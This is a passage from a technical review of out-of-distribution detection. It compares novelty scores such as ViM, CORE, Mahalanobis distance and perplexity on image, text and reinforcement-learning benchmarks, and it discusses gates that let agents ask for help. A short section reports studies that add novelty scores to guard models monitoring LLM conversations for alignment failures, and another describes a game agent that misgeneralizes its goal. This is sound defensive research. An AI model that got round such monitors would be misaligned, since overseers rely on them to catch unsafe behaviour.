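Larger networks and more training data can produce features that distinguish more kinds of object. Li and colleagues repeated the oracle test on twelve networks, up to a very large DINOv2 transformer. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error shrank slowly, and even with the largest network its AUROC was more than five points short of perfect. The best of six ordinary scores, which included ViM and relative Mahalanobis distance, had a lower AUROC than the oracle on every network. Using the new images to choose the directions would have closed much of that gap.

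The ordinary scores did improve. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, MSP accepted 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD images on a ResNet-50 and 56.2% on the large DINOv2. Barkley and colleagues found larger gains for Mahalanobis distance on other near sets, so the slow improvement is more characteristic of this benchmark than of near shifts in general.

Pretraining can also make the gains look larger than they are. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks, and some of the best had been trained on the full ImageNet collection, which is also the source of ImageNet-OOD's images. Those networks detected the new classes much better than others of similar accuracy, probably because their training data had included those classes.

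### ViM adds a logit for the unknown

If one family fails where the other succeeds, a combination might do well on both near and far shifts. The best-known attempt is ViM (virtual-logit matching), which Wang, Li, Feng and Zhang proposed in 2022. It computes an extra logit from the features and appends it to the classifier's logits to represent "none of the known classes".

1. Shift the features so that the last layer has no constant terms.
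2. Find the main directions in which the training features vary, and measure the length r of whatever part of an input's features lies outside them.
3. Multiply r by a constant α, chosen so that αr and the largest real logit have the same average on the training data.
4. Treat αr as an extra logit and compute its softmax probability.

The novelty score is

exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

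*GAFD-CC* (2025) describes the split as one between class-relevant and class-irrelevant directions. ViM divides the directions by variance, however, so its split matches class relevance only approximately.

Taking logarithms shows that the score rises exactly when αr + E rises, where E is the energy score. ViM therefore ranks inputs by the sum of a feature-based score and a logit-based one. The next table uses a made-up three-class classifier. For known images, the largest logit is typically 10 and r is typically 5, so α is 2.

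| Image | Logits | r | αr + E | ViM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical known image | 10, 2, 1 | 5 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| New, unusual features | 10, 2, 1 | 8 | 6.0 | 0.998 |
| New, weak evidence for every class | 4, 2, 1 | 5 | 5.8 | 0.997 |
| New, unusual features but very confident | 16, 2, 1 | 8 | 0.0 | 0.50 |

ViM catches the second image, which energy alone would miss, and the third, which the feature part alone would miss. But in the fourth, strong evidence for a known class cancels the unusual features, so ViM misses an image that the feature part alone would have caught.

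ViM's feature part also explains why ViM often ranks below MSP on the leaderboard's near sets and above it on the far ones. The feature part measures the narrow directions, which can reveal a far shift but often add only noise when the shift is near.

### Adding two ordinary scores

To check whether combining helps in general, Li and colleagues built a simpler hybrid, Hybrid-Add, which puts MSP and Mahalanobis distance on a common scale and adds them. With some networks, the sum beat both of its parts on textures. On iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, it had no clear advantage over the better of the two, and ViM did not consistently beat MSP and Mahalanobis distance either.

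Adding the two scores can help only where their errors differ. The logits are computed from the features, so if dogs have the same features as cats, they also have the same logits, and no combination of the two scores can separate them. Where only one score is informative, including the other adds noise.

### CORE separates the parts before adding them

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, argue that earlier hybrids fail because both of their parts use the same full feature vector. CORE first splits the features f into a part along the weights w of the predicted class and a remainder:

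f = (f·w / ‖w‖²) w + q

The first part determines the logit of the predicted class, apart from any constant term. The remainder q is at right angles to w, so it has no effect on that logit. Yang, Kim and Bahk found that the remainders of known images from one class tend to point in a similar direction. They compute the mean direction m of each class from training images and measure how well a new input matches it:

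M = cos(q, m)

Suppose w points along the first of three feature dimensions and m along the second. A known image with features (4, 3, 0) has remainder (0, 3, 0), so M is 1. A new image with features (4, 0, 3) has the same logit, but its remainder is (0, 0, 3), so M is 0. An image with features (4, 30, 0) also gets an M of 1, because the cosine ignores the remainder's length. ViM's feature part instead measures length and ignores direction.

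CORE then standardises the energy E and the match M, using their means and standard deviations on known data. Written so that higher means newer, the score is

(E − mean of E) / (standard deviation of E) − (M − mean of M) / (standard deviation of M)

Across five networks, each tested on eight OOD sets, the average AUROC was 80.6% for energy alone, 81.3% for the match alone and 84.9% for their sum. The sum also had the highest average on each network.

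Yang, Kim and Bahk explain this by noting that the two parts of the features are at right angles, which they expect to make the scores' mistakes roughly independent. The right angle does not guarantee independence, because the two parts can still be correlated across images. Energy also uses the logits of all the classes, and the remainder can affect every logit except the predicted one. On known images, the correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.06 on a Swin transformer to 0.49 on a WideResNet.

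They also describe the sum as an "or" rule, under which either kind of anomaly triggers detection. But a very familiar result on one score can offset an anomaly in the other, as in the last row of the ViM example. The paper also tests a rule closer to "or", which takes roughly the more suspicious of the two scores. It averaged 83.8%, about a point below the sum. Letting the scores offset each other helped on average, although some clear anomalies can go unnoticed as a result.

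### CORE's near and far results

The next table averages the published per-dataset AUROC within the near and far groups. It compares CORE with the best single-family score, chosen separately for near and far sets. ReAct and SCALE count as logit-based here because they compute logits from altered features. CoP and CoRP are feature-based scores that use the main directions of the training features.

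| Network | CORE, near | Best single score, near | CORE, far | Best single score, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.4% | 79.9% (maximum logit) | 83.3% | 84.5% (CoRP) |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.6% | 78.5% (maximum logit) | 81.9% | 82.4% (Mahalanobis, unit length) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.0% | 79.3% (SCALE) | 90.1% | 92.0% (ReAct) |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 80.2% | 80.3% (Mahalanobis, unit length) | 86.8% | 86.3% (Mahalanobis, unit length) |
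| Swin-B, ImageNet | 88.9% | 88.6% (CoP) | 91.9% | 90.2% (Mahalanobis) |

CORE beats the best single score on both near and far sets only on Swin-B, where its near-shift lead is 0.3 points. On the two CIFAR-100 networks, it scores below the best single score on both near and far sets. None of the other hybrids in the paper, including ViM and NNGuide, beats the best single score on both near and far sets for any of the five networks.

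CORE's near-shift win on ResNet-50 depends on one dataset, ImageNet-O. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) explains that ImageNet-O consists of images of new classes that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to known ones. This puts logit-based scores at a disadvantage, especially on a ResNet-50. On the other two near sets, CORE averages 75.1%, compared with 77.8% for SCALE and 75.5% for the maximum logit.

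CORE shows the familiar trade-off on the CIFAR-100 networks. It beats energy alone on far sets by 2.8 points with the ResNet-18 and 5.1 with the WideResNet, but trails it on near sets by 1.4 and 0.7 points. Yang, Kim and Bahk acknowledge that the match score weakens when the new classes are very similar to the old, since the remainders of both can then point in the same direction.

However, the best single score for each case is a demanding standard, because nobody can choose it without knowing the network and the new images in advance. A fairer test for a user is to fix one score for all five networks. CORE then averages 81.2% on near sets and 86.8% on far ones, compared with 79.0% and 85.6% for the best single score, Mahalanobis distance with unit-length features. CORE is therefore a good default in these tests, even though it rarely beats the best score for a particular case.

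The ImageNet comparison also favours scores that need little data, since every detector that needed training images was given only about 13 per class. On ViT-B/16, averaged over all eight OOD sets, nearest-neighbour distance improves from 44.8% to 77.8% with the full training set, which makes it a much stronger competitor than the main results suggest. CORE still leads, rising from 84.3% to 85.1%, while Mahalanobis distance with unit-length features rises from 84.1% to 84.8%.

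*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NNGuide, another hybrid, as better than nearest-neighbour distance on near shifts and worse on far ones. The CIFAR-100 results in *CORE* show the same pattern, with near-shift gains of 1.1 and 0.3 points and far-shift losses of 0.4 and 2.5. On the ImageNet networks, NNGuide beats nearest-neighbour distance on both near and far shifts, but the shortage of training images probably explains much of this advantage.

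### Hybrids on a harder near set

ImageNet-O consists of images chosen because they fool one particular network. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this by looking for new classes within ImageNet. They took validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the thousand classes, and had annotators check each one. They kept 655 images that clearly show something else, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) that was originally labelled as an electric ray. Because these images come from the same collection as the known ones, a detector can't rely on a difference in source.

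The study tested 21 detectors on eight networks. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, even the best combination of detector and network accepted 64.4% of new images. Neither hybrid, ViM or NNGuide, had the best AUROC on any network. ViM accepted the smallest share of new images on one network, a DINOv2 model, with 68.7% against 69.3% for relative Mahalanobis distance. With only 655 images, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

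Feature-based scores, usually a version of Mahalanobis distance, had the best AUROC on seven of the eight networks. The shift here is very near, so this result counts against the rule that logit-based scores work better on near shifts and distance-based scores on far ones. It fits Müller and Hein's finding that, on strong pretrained networks, Mahalanobis distance with unit-length features usually beats MSP on both near and far shifts.

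No detector was best on every OOD set, even with the network held fixed. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested detectors on a large EVA02 transformer and compared the share of new images each one accepted on 15 OOD sets. Seven detectors ranked first on at least one set. ViM ranked first on iNaturalist and SSB-hard, and NNGuide ranked first on scenes.

### Supplying examples or names of new classes

If the missing information is what new inputs look like, a developer could try to supply it. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. The network then put bottles and cans in this third class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

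Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on extra images, has a different drawback. In another test, Li and colleagues found that it improved the detection of most new classes for a CIFAR-10 network but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed, because the network had learned to assign low confidence to images it should still have classified.

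Models that match images with text, such as CLIP, can instead use a list of names. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave eight such models the names of the thousand known classes and a second list naming other things. The novelty score, taken from the earlier method NegLabel, is the share of an image's total similarity that falls on the second list. When that list held the correct names of the new classes, the models accepted an average of 13.8% of the new images as known, compared with 77.8% for the best scores without a second list. The models' features therefore contained most of the information needed to detect the new classes, as in Li and colleagues' tests with chosen directions.

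A real system would not have those names, so Rozumnyi and colleagues tried two substitutes: dictionary words chosen to be unlike the known classes, and close relatives of each known class generated by a language model. The table gives the average share of new images accepted, so lower is better.

| New images | Dictionary words | Close relatives | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% |
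| Scenes (Places) | 47.7% | 73.4% | 63.1% |
| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% |
| Mislabelled ImageNet images | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% |

The ranking of the two lists reverses between near and far sets, although the models and scoring formula stay the same. Dictionary words work much better for plants and scenes, while close relatives work better for the mislabelled ImageNet images. Using both lists beat using either alone on 8 of the 13 other OOD sets in the paper, including NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. On the remaining five, adding close relatives to the dictionary words made detection worse, and on plants it let through more than four times as many images.

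## Text: unfamiliar style against unfamiliar meaning

Far shifts in image benchmarks usually change both what a picture shows and how it looks, so it is hard to tell which change a detector responds to. The two are easier to separate in text. People praise films and restaurants in much the same words, and a news site can cover a new topic in its usual style. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) used such cases to compare classifier confidence with a density score, which measures how probable a text is under a model of the training data. The density score did better when the style or subject matter changed, and confidence did better when the classes changed.

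### Perplexity

Their density score is perplexity. A language model reads a text from left to right and gives each next word a probability. (Real models use tokens, which can be parts of words.) If the T words of a text have probabilities p₁ to p_T, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T)

Suppose a model trained on film reviews assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 to the words in "the film was great". Their product is 0.001, so the perplexity is about 5.6. Replacing "film" with "soup" might lower the second probability to 0.002, which would raise the perplexity to about 15. A classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative relies mostly on "great", so it may be equally confident about both sentences.

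To explain the difference, Arora, Huang and He divide a text's features into a semantic part s, which depends on the label y, and a background part b, which does not. If the two parts are independent, the density of a text x is p(s) p(b), while Bayes' rule gives the label probabilities as

p(y | x) = p(s | y) p(b) p(y) / (p(s) p(b)) = p(s | y) p(y) / p(s)

The background cancels, much as the second feature of input Q dropped out of the cat and dog logits in the first example. But it stays in the density, where it can help detect a change of style but adds noise when only the classes change. Arora, Huang and He call a change in b a background shift, which is close to what image researchers call a covariate shift.

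### Fourteen pairs of datasets

They measured confidence as the MSP of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters, after fine-tuning it to classify the known data. They measured perplexity with GPT-2, a text generator of similar size, fine-tuned on the same data. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. SNLI, MNLI and RTE contain pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first. The last column shows how much the classifier's accuracy changed on the new data, in percentage points.

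| Known | New | Perplexity | MSP | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New classes** | | | | |
| Five news topics | 36 other topics | 60.2% | 78.9% | – |
| Four Wikipedia classes | Ten other classes | 75.4% | 88.8% | – |
| **New background** | | | | |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9% | 66.2% | −1.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7% | 57.5% | +0.6 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 96.9% | 82.6% | −6.3 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9% | 67.1% | −0.1 |
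| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9% | 85.9% | −9.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 86.6% | 61.8% | −5.0 |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6% | 78.7% | −22.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7% | 75.6% | −12.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2% | 45.1% | +6.9 |
| RTE | MNLI | 81.4% | 55.5% | +2.2 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 75.7% | 56.1% | −4.4 |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0% | 76.5% | −8.3 |

Perplexity outperformed MSP on 11 of the 12 background shifts, and its average lead across all 12 was 20 points. A further test used five genres of MNLI, including fiction, travel writing and telephone conversations, and each genre served in turn as the known data. Perplexity did better in all 20 comparisons, and MSP never scored above 59.2%.

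There is much less evidence about new classes. It comes from two pairs, and the ranking in one of them flips when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the new Wikipedia texts. Perplexity then raises fewer false alarms than MSP. The two kinds of shift also start from different known data, so the main results don't show the same two trained models changing order.

A supplementary test comes closer to that, using IMDB reviews that annotators had rewritten with as few edits as possible to make positive reviews negative and negative ones positive. Arora, Huang and He count this as a semantic shift, although the two classes stay the same. With IMDB as the known data, perplexity beats MSP by 14.3 points on SST-2 and 10.8 on Yelp, but scores 10.2 points lower on the rewritten reviews (53.5% against 63.7%).

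MSP's poor results on background shifts are also less serious than they look, because its AUROC was higher where the shift reduced accuracy most. It was at least 75.6% in the five pairs where accuracy fell by more than six points, and at most 67.1% in the other seven. The SST-2 classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp than on its own test data, so there was little reason for its confidence to drop. Arora, Huang and He suggest that when the shift is mostly in the background, adapting the model to new domains may be more useful than detecting them.

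They also varied the size of each shift. In one test, they added unrelated text to film reviews, using one source for the known data and another for the new. Lengthening this text helped perplexity more than MSP, while moving more news topics from the known data to the new data helped MSP more. A larger RoBERTa narrowed the gap between the two methods on IMDB against Yelp, perhaps because it had learned some background features, but made little difference on the new news topics.

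### Repetition and length

Perplexity can also miss text that any reader would find odd. One set of test sentences repeats the phrase "and true is true" five times. With MNLI as the known data, perplexity detected these sentences with an AUROC of 19.6%, far worse than guessing, while MSP was close to guessing at 51.6%.

A language model quickly comes to assign high probability to a repeated phrase. Suppose a ten-word sentence has a probability of 0.1 per word, and so a perplexity of 10. Suppose we then add a four-word phrase five times, and each of its words has a probability of 0.01 the first time and 0.9 in the four repeats. The perplexity of the whole text falls to about 4.2, so the odd text looks more familiar than the ordinary sentence.

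In these specially constructed tests, MSP beat perplexity on four of the five background shifts, including added negations and spelling errors. The exception was HANS, a set of sentences built from templates, where perplexity reached 98.3% and MSP 55.0%. The rule about style and meaning therefore holds better for changes of domain than for arbitrary changes that don't change the label.

A score that uses the probability of the whole text, without averaging over words, depends on the text's length. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, tested this raw likelihood on Llama 2, a large language model. With long newsgroup posts as the known data, the 7-billion-parameter model detected short film reviews with an AUROC of only 0.8%, because short texts have higher total probabilities. On three near-shift sets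 of user requests, the same score had an AUROC between 82.1% and 96.0%. The far shift was harder for this detector than the near ones because of text length, which has little to do with style or meaning.

The proposed remedy divides the pretrained model's likelihood by the fine-tuned model's. It works like relative Mahalanobis distance, with the pretrained model as the background, and cancels much of the effect of length. The ratio beat the raw likelihood on all three far-shift datasets and all three near-shift ones. But on spam text messages, the ratio scored 86.6% and the raw likelihood 96.0%. Spammers often misspell words on purpose, so their messages look improbable to the pretrained model too, and the division removes part of the signal. The background model helps only if the new inputs resemble its training data.

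### Near and far summaries

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), Ren, Luo and colleagues extend relative Mahalanobis distance to models that write text in response to an input. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on BBC News articles. The near sets were articles from other news publishers, and the far sets were Reddit stories, forum discussions and chat conversations.

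Their perplexity measures how probable the model's own summary is under the model, given the article. It is therefore closer to MSP than to a density of the input, and it differs from the perplexity score that Arora, Huang and He use.

To compute the distances, they average the model's final-layer features over all the tokens of the input or output, which gives one vector per text. Because the data has no classes, they fit a single Gaussian to the BBC vectors. They fit a second, background Gaussian to a broad collection of web pages and subtract the distance to it from the distance to the first. For outputs, they fit the first Gaussian to summaries written by people and the second to the model's own summaries of the web pages.

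| Score | CNN/DailyMail (near) | Newsroom (near) | Three far sets, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of output | 42.4% | 66.5% | 85.3% |
| Energy of output | 46.0% | 59.2% | 94.7% |
| Nearest neighbour, input | 88.7% | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| Mahalanobis, input | 65.1% | 79.9% | 98.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 82.8% | 93.0% | 99.8% |
| Mahalanobis, output | 94.4% | 93.3% | 98.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 95.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |

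Relative Mahalanobis distance beats perplexity on every dataset, so their order does not change between near and far shift. Perplexity does worse than random guessing on CNN/DailyMail. One common failure there was the summary "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that the model can probably predict easily even when it has nothing to do with the article. Among the scores computed from the input, nearest-neighbour distance beats plain Mahalanobis distance on average across the near-shift datasets and loses on average across the far-shift ones, but its near-shift lead comes entirely from CNN/DailyMail.

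Subtracting the background does not worsen far-shift detection here, although it does on some ImageNet networks. This is probably because the background comes from web pages rather than the training data. A direction's contribution to the distance cancels only if BBC articles and web pages have the same mean and variance in that direction. If the means are equal but the web pages have four times the variance, three quarters of the plain distance remains.

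The researchers also trained a simple classifier to separate BBC features from web features. It detected CNN/DailyMail even better, with 98.9% on the output side, but it gave near and far texts similar scores. Relative Mahalanobis distance placed the near sets between the BBC articles and the far sets. This ordering is useful if the system should still summarise articles that are only slightly unfamiliar.

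For translation, they trained an English–French model and tested it on nine other collections. Relative Mahalanobis distance on the input beat perplexity on eight of them, for example by 95.7% to 65.7% on the Koran and 95.9% to 34.3% on software texts. On legal texts, both scored 39%. The legal collection counted as OOD only because it came from another source. It shared more of its vocabulary with the training data than the held-out test set did, and the model translated it better than any other set.

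### Deciding when to withhold an output

A summary of an unfamiliar article may still be good, so Ren, Luo and colleagues also asked which score best predicts quality. Workers rated 100 summaries from each of four sets. The table gives Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that a score orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly.

| Source | Perplexity | Relative Mahalanobis, output | Both |
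|---|---|---|---|
| BBC (known) | 0.256 | 0.053 | 0.250 |
| CNN/DailyMail (near) | 0.186 | 0.177 | 0.350 |
| Reddit stories (far) | 0.081 | 0.214 | 0.168 |
| Chat conversations (far) | 0.068 | 0.314 | 0.237 |
| All four together | 0.300 | 0.385 | 0.415 |

The two scores do change rank when they are used to predict quality. Perplexity is better on familiar articles, they are about equal on the near set, and relative Mahalanobis distance is better on the far sets. With 100 summaries per set, a τ below about 0.13 could easily be chance, so the weaker score in the known and far rows may not predict quality.

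To combine perplexity and distance, the researchers rank all the outputs by each score, convert the ranks to percentiles and add them. A summary at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance gets 110, and one at the 60th and 40th gets 100, so the system withholds the first one sooner. This rule removed summaries of Reddit stories and chat conversations first, and kept nearly all the BBC and CNN/DailyMail summaries until it had withheld about 30% of the total. At almost every rate of withholding, the remaining summaries had higher average quality with the sum than with either score alone.

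In translation, by contrast, perplexity predicted quality better than relative Mahalanobis distance within every collection, familiar or not. Adding the distance to perplexity raised τ from 0.286 to 0.361 on all collections combined, but lowered it from 0.222 to 0.161 on the Koran. The distance seems to improve the combined result mainly by separating easy collections from hard ones, rather than good translations from bad ones within a collection.

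### Near and far tests on large language models

The clearest comparison on larger models, *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023), found no reversal. It tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. In the far tests, the new texts came from different datasets than the known texts, usually with a different task. In the near tests, the known and new texts were CLINC requests from the same domain, either banking or travel, with half of the request types held out as new. Each cell gives the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance, then of MSP.

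| Known data | 7B, not fine-tuned | 65B, not fine-tuned | 7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (far) | 99.1 / 90.5 | 99.1 / 77.6 | 99.3 / 94.7 |
| Newsgroup posts (far) | 99.7 / 44.1 | 100 / 61.6 | 99.5 / 95.9 |
| Banking requests (near) | 89.6 / 72.0 | 95.1 / 82.3 | 95.8 / 93.6 |
| Travel requests (near) | 89.5 / 58.4 | 95.9 / 73.9 | 98.0 / 94.2 |

Mahalanobis distance beats both MSP and energy in all these settings. Much of its lead over MSP before fine-tuning comes from the way MSP works on a text generator. MSP uses the probability of the first token of each class name, and an untuned model often doesn't answer with a class name. After fine-tuning, the lead is 2.2 to 4.6 points.

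These near shifts change meaning within one domain, where Arora, Huang and He found confidence stronger than perplexity. The results are compatible because these researchers compared confidence with perplexity, not with a distance between features. Fine-tuning groups features by class, so a distance between them can reflect meaning as well as style.

The ranking becomes less stable with little training data. After fine-tuning on five examples per class, energy beat Mahalanobis distance on banking requests, 90.3% to 86.3%, but lost on newsgroup posts, 94.7% to 98.3%. With ten examples, Mahalanobis distance won all four tests. With one example, it scored exactly 50%, because a single example gives no information about how a class varies. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) addresses this weakness with a more stable estimate of the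 covariance matrix.

Distances between outputs are harder to use in mathematics because problems from different fields can have the same answer, such as "12", so their output features overlap. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, instead average how much the Mahalanobis distance changes from one layer to the next. Features settle in the later layers on familiar problems but keep changing on new ones. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on simple arithmetic problems, then used other word problems as near shifts and fields such as geometry and number theory as far ones. The paper reports that the averaged score beat the traditional ones on mathematical reasoning.

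### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent work on language models mostly addresses other questions. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) added novelty scores to a guard model, which checks conversations for unsafe behaviour. Adding both Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised the average share of failures caught from 39% to 45%. Their test sets separate unusual prompts from ordinary prompts with unusual responses, rather than near shift from far shift.

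*Trust The Typical* (2026) reports much worse results for novelty scores used alone to find unsafe text. Energy, nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance all had an FPR@95 above 80%, and the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance ranged from 22% to 73%. A harmful request can be written in ordinary language, so this partly tests whether harmful text is also novel. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) covers 192 combinations of known and new prompts, but it measures the distance between whole sets of prompts and does not rank detectors.

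None of these studies compares logit-based and feature-based scores on near and far prompts with the same current model. Barkley and colleagues' tests on Qwen3 come closest, but both of their detectors are feature-based. It is therefore unclear whether the reversal holds for current language models, and the older LLaMA results give some reason to doubt it.

The question is also harder to pose for such models because training on much of the web blurs the line between familiar and unfamiliar text, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) points out. Perplexity can instead measure familiarity by degree. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that a statement's perplexity closely tracks how often its word sequences occur in the pretraining data, so it is a reasonable measure of how familiar the wording is. However, a new idea in common words can still have low perplexity.

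### Style against meaning is not far against near

The two distinctions overlap in only one place. The table uses the first version of OpenOOD's definitions of near and far.

| | Known classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | Ordinary ID input | Near shift |
| New style | Background shift | Far shift |

Arora, Huang and He compare the top right cell with the bottom left one. The image benchmarks compare the top right with the bottom right, which adds a change of style. That change probably helps distance scores improve relative to MSP. But a background shift alone is neither near nor far in the table. *OpenOOD v1.5* counts restyled images of known classes as familiar, so a detector that flags them loses points there but gains them in Arora, Huang and He's tests.

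The summarisation sets don't fit the table, because summaries have no classes. All five differ from the BBC articles in source and style, and the researchers confirmed the division into near and far by counting shared words. CNN/DailyMail had a vocabulary overlap of 31% with the BBC training data, close to the 32% for the BBC test articles, while the chat conversations had 10%. Here, near and far are two degrees of the same kind of change. The far tests on LLaMA don't fit the table either, because they replace the whole task. Arora, Huang and He left such cases out because users usually know what a system is for.

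## Choosing a score that decides when an agent acts and when it asks

A gate lets an agent act while its novelty score is below a threshold and makes it ask for help otherwise. Nearly all the rankings so far come from separate images or texts, but an agent faces a sequence of inputs. As Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), its actions help determine what it sees next, so one missed case can lead to others. An alarm is also of little use if it comes after the mistake.

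### Asking after the coin has gone by

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested gates in CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to reach the coin. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it. When the agent asked for help, a second agent trained on the test levels chose the next action.

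The first five scores tested were based on the agent's action probabilities, and included the top probability, the maximum logit and the entropy. With each of them, the agent reached the coin more often than it did without help, and the five results did not differ significantly. But the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in an unusual place.

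Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and scores new ones by their distance from it. It beat the action-based scores when applied to the agent's features, but only barely when applied to the raw images. Asking for help at random, with the same probability at every step, also clearly beat the action-based scores and did about as well as Deep SVDD on features. They suspect that random asking works because it spreads the questions over the whole level, so some help arrives early.

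The researchers trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when to ask, which a real developer could not do, and both far outperformed every score. The controller given the raw images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, and seemed to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

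Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin, because running right was enough to earn the reward in training. Li and colleagues' three-class network had the same problem with cats and dogs. Moving the coin is a small shift in appearance, changing only a few pixels, but it makes the agent fail at its task.

### A price for every question

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. At test time the agent met larger grids, harder levels or unfamiliar objects. The paper's benchmark, YRC-Bench, subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for each step on which an expert acts. The penalty is a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps and α is 0.4, the agent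 loses 0.04 points for each step of help, or 1.2 points for 30 steps. The final result combines several values of α, because users differ in how much they mind being asked.

The developer of a gate has no test data for setting the threshold, so Danesh and colleagues simulate the test using training tasks. They train a weaker version of the agent on fewer tasks and use the fully trained agent as its expert. They then choose the threshold that gives this pair the best result. In most environments, choosing the threshold under the true test conditions improved results only slightly.

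No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random was again among the strongest. Logit-based scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments, mostly games and robot tasks. But Deep SVDD on the agent's features had beaten the action-based scores in Trinh and colleagues' version of CoinRun.

The comparison with Deep SVDD needs some caution because Danesh and colleagues ran Deep SVDD with a software library's default settings. Also, in their appendix, the agent hands over control when its anomaly score is below the threshold, the reverse of the rule in the main text. This may be only a wording error, but if the code did the same, the test was unfair to Deep SVDD.

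A controller trained on the test environment did substantially better than the ordinary methods in ten environments. Danesh and colleagues attribute the gap to the gates, because a threshold on one score is a very simple rule. Each environment has only one kind of shift, so the benchmark cannot show whether the best score changes between small and large shifts.

### Small and large disturbances

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) tests shift size directly. The study disturbed two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and moving a robot arm to a target (Reacher). The five disturbances, such as noise in the actions or a change in body mass, each had a minor and a severe version.

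The paper compares two detectors. PEDM predicts the next state from the current state and action, and uses its prediction error as the score. DEXTER, the paper's own method, measures how unusual the pattern over the last ten states is. The AUROCs are averaged over the ten combinations of task and disturbance.

| Detector | Minor | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 64.6% | 92.8% |
| DEXTER | 74.0% | 65.1% |

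In eight of the ten combinations, DEXTER ranks ahead of PEDM on the minor version and behind it on the severe one. A small disturbance changes each step only slightly, so it is easy to miss in the prediction error at a single step but can still show up as a pattern over ten steps. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute DEXTER's weakness on severe disturbances to the longer stretch of data it needs.

They also measured how soon each detector would raise an alarm. They added up how far each score exceeded its usual average and raised the alarm when the total passed a limit. If the limit is 2, an excess of 0.1 per step triggers the alarm after about 20 steps, and an excess of 1 per step triggers it after about two. They set the limit so that about 1% of undisturbed episodes would trigger a false alarm.

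On Cartpole, the reversal also appeared in how quickly the detectors raised alarms. PEDM took one to three steps to detect severe disturbances, while DEXTER took at least 50. For minor disturbances, DEXTER took 42 to 48 steps and PEDM at least 76. But on Reacher, DEXTER was also faster on four of the five severe disturbances. For one of them, a change in action strength, PEDM had an AUROC of 95% but took 197 steps on average, nearly the whole episode. DEXTER had an AUROC of only 69% but took 53 steps.

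Mittag and colleagues found a similar gap between a detector's AUROC and how quickly it raises an alarm. They tested eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated moon landing, with 20 disturbed episodes per fault. PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 87.4%, but took an average of 272 out of a possible 334 steps to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score seen on held-out normal data, and few faults exceeded it quickly. When the fault exaggerated the lander's movements, PEDM had an AUROC of 92.7% and took 297 steps, while a detector based on patterns over time had an AUROC of 89.9% and took 27.

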